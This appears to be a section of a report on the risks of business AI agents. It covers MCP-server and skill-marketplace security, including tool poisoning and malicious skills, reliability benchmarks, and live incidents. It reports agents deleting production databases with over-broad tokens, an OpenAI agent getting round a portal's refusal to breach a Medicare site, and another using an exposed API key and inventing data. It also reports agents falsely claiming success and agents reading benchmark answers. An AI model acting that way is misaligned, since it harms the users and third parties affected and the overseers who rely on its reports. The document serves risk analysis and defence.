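Surveys of MCP servers give very different results, partly because they count different things. According to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source servers in 2025 and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning (instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description) in 5.5%. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects in six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned.

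*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is the largest recent survey of the official registry. It covers all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026 and scans the source code of 14,353 for suspicious patterns. The scanner flagged at least one high-severity weakness in 11.1% of the scanned servers. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real. Corrected for false alarms, the share of servers with a high-severity weakness is about 7.6%. Most of the servers with a real weakness accept network connections without proper authentication.

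Kraishan found no tool poisoning, which suggests that the blatant form is rare in the official registry and that careless configuration is the more common problem. The result does not prove that tool poisoning has disappeared, because the scanner would miss disguised instructions and the 2025 study used a different method on different servers.

Servers also change after people install them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had silently changed a description or another detail while keeping the same identifiers. In an overlapping measure, 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host. Most moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the customer's software can distinguish a routine move from a hijacking. The registry keeps no history of tool definitions, so the true rate of change may be higher. Servers with silent changes had about three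 times the odds of a high-severity weakness, perhaps because their developers are less careful. A server's popularity on GitHub was almost unrelated to its safety.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet in July 2026, because scanning source code cannot show how a server is set up in use. The tests found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including ways to manipulate databases. Of these servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, though a server that offers only public information may not need a login. The sample leaves out servers inside company networks. Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, which would be a problem for any workflow that relied on them.

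### Add-on skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts for it to run. Once installed, it can direct the agent to use any access the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Half appeared able to run shell commands, and 13% to reach credentials. These abilities may be legitimate, but users can rarely see them before installing a skill.

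Skills can list the tools they use. The list removes approval prompts for those tools but doesn't block the skill from using others. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers had such a list, and 59% of the lists understated what the skill could do.

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from under 0.2% to about 12%. The estimates below come from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), *MalSkills* (2026), Pandey and colleagues, and a Koi Research audit cited in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). ClawHub is the skill marketplace for OpenClaw.

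| Source | Skills examined | What counted as malicious | Number or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Harmful behaviour confirmed by running suspicious skills | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven marketplaces | A software alert that two reviewers confirmed | 400 (about 0.3%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | An automated verdict of suspicious or malicious | About 5% |
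| Koi Research, cited by Koc and colleagues | 2,857 on ClawHub | A finding of malice in the audit | 341 (12%) |

Together, these figures don't give a reliable rate for skills in general. The first two are probably too low, because the researchers confirmed only skills that software had already flagged. The third may be too high, because Pandey and colleagues do not report how many of the automated verdicts were correct. The last describes one marketplace during an active campaign.

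Marketplace scanners often disagree about which skills are risky. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had an alert from just one scanner. Several of the researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw or for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. The researchers argue that each scanner looks for a different kind of danger, so disagreement doesn't mean the scanners are faulty.

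*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared scanners with two experienced reviewers on 180 skills. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills and may not represent the whole marketplace, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a clean scan as approval.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 86.3% of the 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A company that prevents its agents from installing unapproved software would block this method, even if an agent tried to follow the skill's instructions.

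### Three model families

Nearly all the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company that buys a support agent from one vendor and a sales agent from another may therefore lose both in the same outage. An attack that works on one model may also threaten every product built on that model, except those whose own limits block it.

Model suppliers can also disrupt a workflow without any attack. If a supplier updates the model behind an invoice agent, the new model might treat credit notes as invoices or refer fewer doubtful cases to the clerk, even though the agent's tools and permissions stay the same. The company's old test results no longer apply. If the supplier withdraws a model, the company has to test a replacement on the supplier's schedule. An outage in the middle of a task can also cause the agent to enter the same invoice twice when it restarts.

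A package update at FutureSearch in June 2026 shows how such a change can pass tests. The company labels each model request so that it knows which user to charge. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) describes an upgrade to a version of LiteLLM that removed these labels unless an administrator had allowed them. LiteLLM had added this restriction for security and listed it in the release notes, but FutureSearch's staff missed it.

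Requests still succeeded and the suppliers still charged FutureSearch, but its billing software found no labelled costs, so it charged users nothing for six and a half days. The tests had confirmed that the upgrade fixed the problem FutureSearch wanted fixed. Its alerts covered rapid increases in spending but not a fall to zero. An engineer found the fault by chance while checking the cost of an experiment. A fault caused by a model update could be harder to diagnose, because release notes can list a removed feature but not every request that the new model will handle differently.

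The Drift theft also led to an outage when Salesforce, as a precaution, cut its connection to Salesloft's main product. Mandiant found no evidence that the attackers had gone beyond limited reconnaissance in that product, and the connection returned on 7 September 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2025). In the meantime, Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would keep working from the data last copied from Salesforce. An agent could therefore write a summary that looked normal but missed recent changes to a deal.

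### Remedies and their gaps

Pinning means specifying the exact version of each package to install. A lock file also records a checksum for each package, so the installer can reject an altered file. Pinning kept the malicious LiteLLM versions out of builds that did not update during the attack. It can't freeze a remote MCP server, because the server's operator controls the code. Pinning also preserves old faults. FutureSearch had become cautious about upgrading LiteLLM, partly because of the March attack. In June it installed an older version that still had the labelling problem, three weeks after LiteLLM had fixed it in newer code. Some suppliers allow customers to pin a model version, but only until the supplier withdraws that version.

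PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. That would have avoided the LiteLLM malware, because PyPI removed it within hours. But a cooldown helps only if someone else finds the malware during the wait, and it delays urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them.

For MCP servers, the harness can save each tool description when a person approves it and block the tool if the description changes. Kraishan recommends similar checks on server addresses and packages. These checks would catch new instructions in a description or a server's move to another host, but not new code behind an unchanged description and address. They could also cause approval fatigue, because the median gap between changed versions was one day among servers that changed.

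A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages inside a product, including those that other packages bring in. It lets staff quickly find out whether an incident affects them. For an agent, the inventory should also cover models, MCP servers, skills and stored tokens, with the access each token gives. A list of packages would not have included a customer's Drift connection. An inventory does not prevent incidents by itself, goes out of date quickly, and may be hard to obtain for a vendor-hosted product.

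Tokens that expire quickly are less useful to a thief who waits to use them. LiteLLM is moving to short-lived release credentials for this reason. But expiry does little to stop an intruder who acts quickly, and one who still controls the token store can take each replacement. Cloudflare now changes the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week, yet the intruder there finished exporting data less than five days after first logging in.

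A fallback supplier can keep an agent running when its usual model is unavailable. The fallback model needs its own tests and should come from a different model family. The software that switches between suppliers, such as LiteLLM, also becomes a dependency.

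## Reliability tests: repeated runs, rewording and injected faults

Two models with the same success rate can behave differently in daily use, which is one reason a fallback model needs its own tests. If a vendor says its invoice agent completes 90% of tasks, that figure doesn't show whether the agent would handle the same invoice correctly tomorrow, or whether it would still work if a clerk worded the request differently or the accounting system responded late. It also doesn't show whether the failures are blank fields or double payments.

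Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. A success rate reported on its own often lacks the definition and the conditions. A test that checks only the final account balance passes an agent that pays a supplier before anyone has approved the payment. It may also fail an agent that stops and refers a doubtful case to a clerk, although Pan and colleagues would call that reliable behaviour.

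Some benchmarks measure whether an agent can complete a job, but not whether it can do so repeatedly. The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. It does not measure whether an agent can process a company's four hundred weekly invoices correctly every week.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long measured reliability separately from average performance. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions and proposes twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

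Consistency is how far an agent gives the same outcome when the same task is run again. Testers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that an agent always completes or always fails, and 0 for a task it completes half the time. Because constant failure also scores 1, the measure makes sense only alongside the success rate. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, the least accurate of fifteen agents completes 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. The consistency dimension also covers whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

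Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. For technical faults, such as a tool that times out,

fault robustness = success rate with faults ÷ success rate without faults, capped at 1

An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 72% with injected faults scores 0.9. The researchers calculate two more ratios the same way, one for reworded instructions and one for changes in data formats and tool interfaces.

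The overall predictability score measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that is 70% confident about everything and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use its confidence to decide which results to check.

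Safety has a narrow meaning here. It covers how often the agent breaks a rule during ordinary work and how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, and each task is scored by its worst violation. One agent on the dashboard broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, so its safety score is 0.97. Even with that high score, an agent handling a thousand tasks a day would break a rule in about sixty of them at the same rate.

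The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare but severe harm, such as a deleted production database. They advise treating safety as a separate requirement.

### Two agents that both succeed nine times in ten

Suppose a company tests two agents on the same thousand invoices, and both succeed 90% of the time. Agent A always gets the same 900 right and the other 100 wrong. Agent B has a 90% chance of getting each invoice right on each attempt.

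For agent A, p is 1 on 90% of the invoices and 0 on the rest. Both (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² equal 1, so its consistency is 1. For agent B, p is 0.9 on every invoice, so its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. If the company ran each invoice five times, agent A would succeed all five times on 90% of them, and agent B on 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Agent A is usually easier to deploy. The company can study the hundred failures and may find, for example, that all the invoices were in foreign currencies. A fixed rule can then send such invoices to a clerk before the agent processes them. Agent B could fail on any invoice, so a clerk has to check them all or the company has to accept a 10% error rate.

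That advantage disappears if agent A's failures have nothing visible in common, because no rule can then identify them. Agent B may be the better choice where software can detect a failed attempt and the attempt has no lasting effect. One retry would raise agent B's success rate from 90% to 99% but leave agent A's unchanged. Retries suit a draft report better than a payment, which may already have left the account.

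Using five runs also slightly overstates agent B's consistency. By luck, it will succeed in all five runs on many invoices, and each of those invoices scores 1, so its measured consistency would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

### How the Princeton researchers tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and changes bookings or issues refunds under a written policy.

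The researchers ran each model on every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set its temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness. Results still varied, because small rounding differences on busy servers can change a model's output.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction, keeping the meaning but adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. For the format test, software renamed data fields and changed date and time formats. For the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests.

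The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten would remain after all three retries, so the agent would receive an error on roughly 2% of its calls.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for rule violations, such as refunding more than the customer had paid or opening an account without checking the caller's identity.

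### What the fifteen models did

Over 24 months of new models, success rates climbed steadily but reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

The scale exaggerates this contrast somewhat. Success rates on the dashboard range from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the agent that fails five tasks in six scores 0.69 for reliability, so that score had much less room to rise. The separate measures are more informative than the overall score.

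Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents often solved a task on some runs but failed it on others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Eight of the 15 agents had a perfect score for fault robustness, which is less impressive because few faults reached them. Rewording caused more trouble, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. For several models, the drops were larger on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage on airline tasks because the agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas misreading a research question can lead to an entirely different search.

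Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination improved less. For every model except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, a supervisor who checked only the airline tasks with low stated confidence would have done little better than by checking them at random.

The newest models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which is another reason to set refund limits in the payment system.

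### Faulty answer keys and other limits

The original airline benchmark has 50 tasks, but earlier research had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A wrong answer key can distort every measure that depends on success. For example, if the key wrongly calls for a refund, an agent that correctly refuses it on all five runs would appear to fail consistently, and its justified confidence would count as overconfidence. Success rates were clearly higher on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent.

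GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. The test software stored the correct answer in a file that the agent could open, and some agents went to websites that host the benchmark's answers. The researchers blocked both routes for the final version. They also corrected the consistency formula, because an earlier draft gave 0 to any task without a unanimous result. Consistency scores from that draft are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

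The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, cover a small part of what companies ask agents to do. It ran each benchmark with a single harness. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in a product that uses a higher setting. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measures is partly subjective.

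The dashboard's newest model dates from May 2026, so the dashboard provides no direct evidence on the models companies are buying at the end of the year. Some newer models appear in tests built around business software.

### Tests on business software

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 tasks built from the procedures of a large payments company. The agent has to find the right rules among 789 documents, some out of date, and the right functions among 601 business tools. It also has to question a simulated customer and get approval for specific transactions.

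A run passes only if the agent reaches the customer's goal, follows the rules at every step and causes no forbidden side effects. Suppose an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays out all $60 has broken the rule, even if a refund restores the balance before the task ends. Ordinary programs, rather than a language model, grade each run from the transaction records.

Claude Opus 5 passed 64.0% of the tasks, but it attempted each task only once, so its consistency is unknown. Several other models attempted each task three times. The last column below shows how often a model would pass all three attempts if its chance of passing were the same on every task.

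| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed in all three runs | Expected if every task were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.3% | 26.0% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43.3% | 22.0% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.7% | 10.0% | 3% |

A model that always passed the same tasks would have equal figures in the first two columns. All four models fall between agent A and agent B. They nearly always pass or nearly always fail some tasks, but their results on others vary from run to run. GPT-6 Sol passed every run on only two tasks in five. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash have the same average, but DeepSeek passed every run on slightly more tasks.

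The strongest models seldom broke a rule. Claude Opus 5 broke one in 4.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 5.3%, so most of their failures were goals they didn't reach. The weaker Qwen3.8-27B broke rules in 28.0% of runs. It reached the goal in 42.0% of runs but passed in only 32.7%, a difference that a test of final outcomes alone would have missed. In four runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash let the customer's cash fall below the required reserve, then restored it before the run ended.

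Zhao and colleagues also looked at why runs failed. Giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the right documents at the start raised its pass rate from 43.3% to 50.0%. Giving it all the customer's facts and requirements in the opening request raised the rate to 70.0%. A company with a similar agent might therefore benefit more from a thorough request form than from a better document search.

### Errors that repeat

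A larger comparison comes from Toloka, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers. De la Gueronniere (2026), in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, reports how 18 models performed on private tasks from seven kinds of business, including logistics, airline operations and a bank's personnel desk. The aim was five runs per task. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded in all five runs on 52% of tasks. For most models, the success rate on a single run was 11 to 23 percentage points higher than the rate of success in all five runs.

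One task concerned a holiday home that was advertised with three bedrooms but had two. GPT-5.5 issued the same $313 refund in all five runs. It correctly classified the refund as full in three runs, but as partial in the other two. All the failed runs contained the same wrong value, as they did here, in about three quarters of the cases where a GPT or Claude model passed a task on some runs and failed it on at least two.

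A majority vote among the five refund runs would have given the right answer, so De la Gueronniere goes too far in concluding that retries and majority votes don't fix such errors. But identical errors do make voting riskier. If an agent gets a task right in only two runs out of five, the correct answer could still win the vote if the wrong answers differ, but it will usually lose if they are all the same.

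Models from different developers also make some of the same errors. When two leading models from different developers failed the same task, they shared at least one identical wrong value 74% of the time, compared with 32% for unrelated tasks. Agreement between such models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

The agents' final messages claimed success about as often after failed runs as after successful ones. On fields meant to alert people to a problem, 74% of the errors came from doing too little, such as leaving out a required notice or failing to flag an exception. Staff who watch only for error messages would miss these cases, so the company's own software should check that required notices exist.

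Toloka's answer keys are a serious weakness in this evidence. In 187 tasks, at least 12 models agreed on an answer that the key marked as wrong. Removing these tasks raised the leading models' scores by 12 to 14 points. De la Gueronniere considers the findings about how models fail more reliable than the scores. However, a wrong key would also make models from rival developers appear to share an error, so errors may overlap less between suppliers than reported.

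Newer models can be just as consistent across repeated runs. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models on simulated versions of products such as Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack. In one task, 16 of the models followed messages in Slack and reported a support ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in all three of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Because each model was consistent, rerunning either one would not show a buyer which was right.

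### How reliability affects the cost of review

Companies can compensate for an unreliable agent by having people check some of its work. The cost of checking depends on how well the agent's stated confidence distinguishes its mistakes from its correct answers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. The agent answers a question, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and states its confidence. A review policy then determines which answers go to a clinician.

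The researchers, from the data and testing company Scale AI, chose the cheapest policy that met a target on one set of cases, then tested it on held-back cases. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Over ten thousand cases, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews, although the two agents look equal on a leaderboard.

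The exact shares depend on the review policy and on assumptions about the reviewers. A target of 76% would also be far too low for many business tasks. The method is still useful because it expresses predictability as a staffing cost, which a company can compare with the savings from the agent.

### Whether better models will make these tests unnecessary

Models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Some people argue that reliability needs no separate tests because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, which would always be consistent and could be fully confident every time, but they say current models are far from perfect.

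The formula supports the objection more than they acknowledge, because high accuracy removes most inconsistency well before it reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 70%, that minimum is only 0.16, so two agents could differ enormously in consistency. At 90% it is 0.64, as with agent B, and at 99% it is 0.96. An agent that succeeds on 99% of single runs will also succeed five times in a row on at least 95% of tasks.

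Agents are far from that level on long business tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol passed fewer than two thirds of runs on *BizAgentBench*. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from professional work, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate at 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. These tasks are hard by design. An agent that only copies order numbers from one system to another may already succeed 99% of the time, and the objection may largely hold for that job.

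Even then, the 99% applies only to the conditions tested, which may not include reworded requests or faults. It also doesn't measure how much harm the remaining 1% could do. An agent that enters ten thousand invoices a month at that rate would get about a hundred wrong, and the company would need to know whether those errors were misspelt names or payments to the wrong supplier.

De la Gueronniere's comparison of older and newer versions of the same models tests the objection more directly. Of the tasks the older version passed only sometimes, the newer version passed between 16% and 49% every time. Of the tasks the older version failed in all five runs, the newer version passed only 1% to 7% every time. So upgrades did make agents more consistent, mainly on tasks they could already do some of the time.

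Every upgrade also broke some tasks that the older version had handled reliably, between 0.6% and 2.0% of the total. After an upgrade, a company therefore has to retest the tasks its agent already did well and the ones it hoped the new model would fix.

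## Incidents in live systems and how agents fail

Tests can't show what a failure costs a real company or how long the repair takes. Incidents in live systems can, at least when they become public. They fall into five kinds according to what the agent did:

- Destructive action: the agent deletes or overwrites something people need.
- Action beyond the task: the agent does something nobody asked for, often with access meant for other work.
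- Following a hostile user: the agent carries out a request from someone who has no right to make it.
- Persisting after a block: a system refuses the agent, and the agent looks for a way around the refusal.
- Wrongly reporting success: the agent tells the user that work is finished or data is genuine when it isn't.

Many incidents involve more than one of these. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which tests advanced AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal what it did. Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, so the catalogue isn't a sample of business use.

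### Two deleted databases

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from written requests. In July 2025, the agent deleted the data in a live production database during a 12-day experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. The agent was working in a development environment, but it could also reach the production database.

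Lemkin reported the loss on X on 18 July. The agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback reverses database changes, although the documentation refers to the development environment.

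Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion and called it unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

A similar loss did more damage in April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened when the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, worked on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing:

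1. The agent met a credential that did not match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
2. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains.
3. It used the token to send a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.
4. Railway's programming interface (API) ran the command at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

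The deletion happened on a Friday and took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all of it. Its reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, differs from Crane's account on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one kind of work. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but that the setup process did not make the choice clear. Crane also believed the only recent backups were deleted with the volume. Railway says it keeps separate offsite copies for disasters,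 and that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

Both sides agree that the token allowed far more than its job required. Cursor and PocketOS had also each given the agent written instructions not to take destructive actions on its own. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to a model, and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

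In both cases, the user asked the agent to explain its actions. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. The agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Neither statement is good evidence of the cause, though Crane calls the second a confession. The log of commands is much better evidence, because a model asked to explain an action writes new text based on the conversation so far, and a plausible explanation may have little to do with what produced the action.

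### Instagram accounts for the asking

In 2026, Meta let an AI support agent help people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. The agent could link a new email address to an account and start a password reset. In a March blog post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said its AI support system could prevent takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations, such as a new location and a changed password.

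Attackers used the agent to take over accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town. The attacker asked for a password reset, opened a chat with the support agent and told it to link a new email address. The agent sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker choose a new password.

The code proved only that the attacker could read their own email. Entering a code sent to the old address would have shown a connection to the account, but the service is also meant to help people who have lost access to their email, so it needs another way to verify their identity. According to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), Meta seemed to rely on location and in some cases asked for a selfie, which attackers faked with AI.

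The attackers took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, where they posted pro-Iranian images. They also claimed to have seized short account names worth more than half a million dollars. The method became widely known on the last weekend of May, but Telegram users had been discussing it since March, according to a 404 Media report cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*.

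Meta spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts. Meta did not explain the fault to Engadget or say how many accounts the attackers had taken.

Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected accounts. MacRumors says the agent appeared to bypass it in some cases. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers said their method failed on accounts that had it. A likely explanation, from Engadget, is that attackers could request a reset for these accounts but could not complete the takeover. If so, the protection that worked was a fixed check that the support agent could not waive.

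Willison (2026) doubts that this was prompt injection, since the attackers made their request openly. The fault was letting a chat agent complete an account recovery in one conversation. Even a model that never followed hidden instructions could have made the same mistake, because changing an email address is an ordinary request and the agent had no reliable way to tell the account's owner from an attacker.

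### An agent that went around a refusal

The agent that breached an Australian Medicare website was running in an internal OpenAI evaluation, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The breach is still relevant to business use because it began with an ordinary research question, unlike the break-ins during laboratory cyber tests. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the agent was looking for public figures on per-person government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

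The agent had access to the internet but no account on the systems it entered. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that gives researchers aggregate figures. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

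OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, taken credentials or deleted anything. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The government plans to move the portal's data to a newer platform. Nobody can undo the disclosure of the files the agent did read, although they seem to have contained little of value.

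Other OpenAI agents behaved similarly. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* reports that in May, one agent could not get photographs from a University of New Mexico digital library. It looked for weaknesses in the site, failed to break in, and then flooded the university's server with requests. Another agent probed the public data site Data USA after a query failed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, identified these cases, and OpenAI says it has contacted the university and Data USA.

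Companies whose agents browse the web or use partners' systems could face the same problem. Limiting the agent's access to the company's own records would not protect outside websites, so the harness also has to restrict which outside addresses the agent can contact and what it can send them.

### How long the victims waited

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not detect the breach. It depended on OpenAI to report the breach and on its own staff to read the email. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from the tabled documents.

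| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the flaw exists |
| 17 September | The responsible minister learns of the breach |
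| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

Services Australia waited 83 days for a warning, including at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the incident. OpenAI attributed the delay after it recorded the incident to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI has since apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and TechRadar reports that the company now accepts it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

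Part of the delay happened within the government. The security staff checked the inbox once a day, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also cover why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports similar delays in two newly disclosed incidents, which OpenAI rated as critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened. At PocketOS, by contrast, Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Owners easily notice a missing database, but they may see no sign of an agent that only reads files.

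### Reports that were false

In May, OpenAI found that one of its models had failed in three ways in a single run while answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the model found an exposed API key (a password for software) and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it invented some and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for.

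A user who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it. In business, invented figures could do more damage than a failed search, because staff might put them into a forecast or a contract. False claims of success were common in Toloka's tests, described earlier.

False reports can also make a failure look worse than it is. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered, and a less persistent customer might have believed it and started rebuilding. So staff can't rely on an agent's report to decide whether a task succeeded or how to repair the damage.

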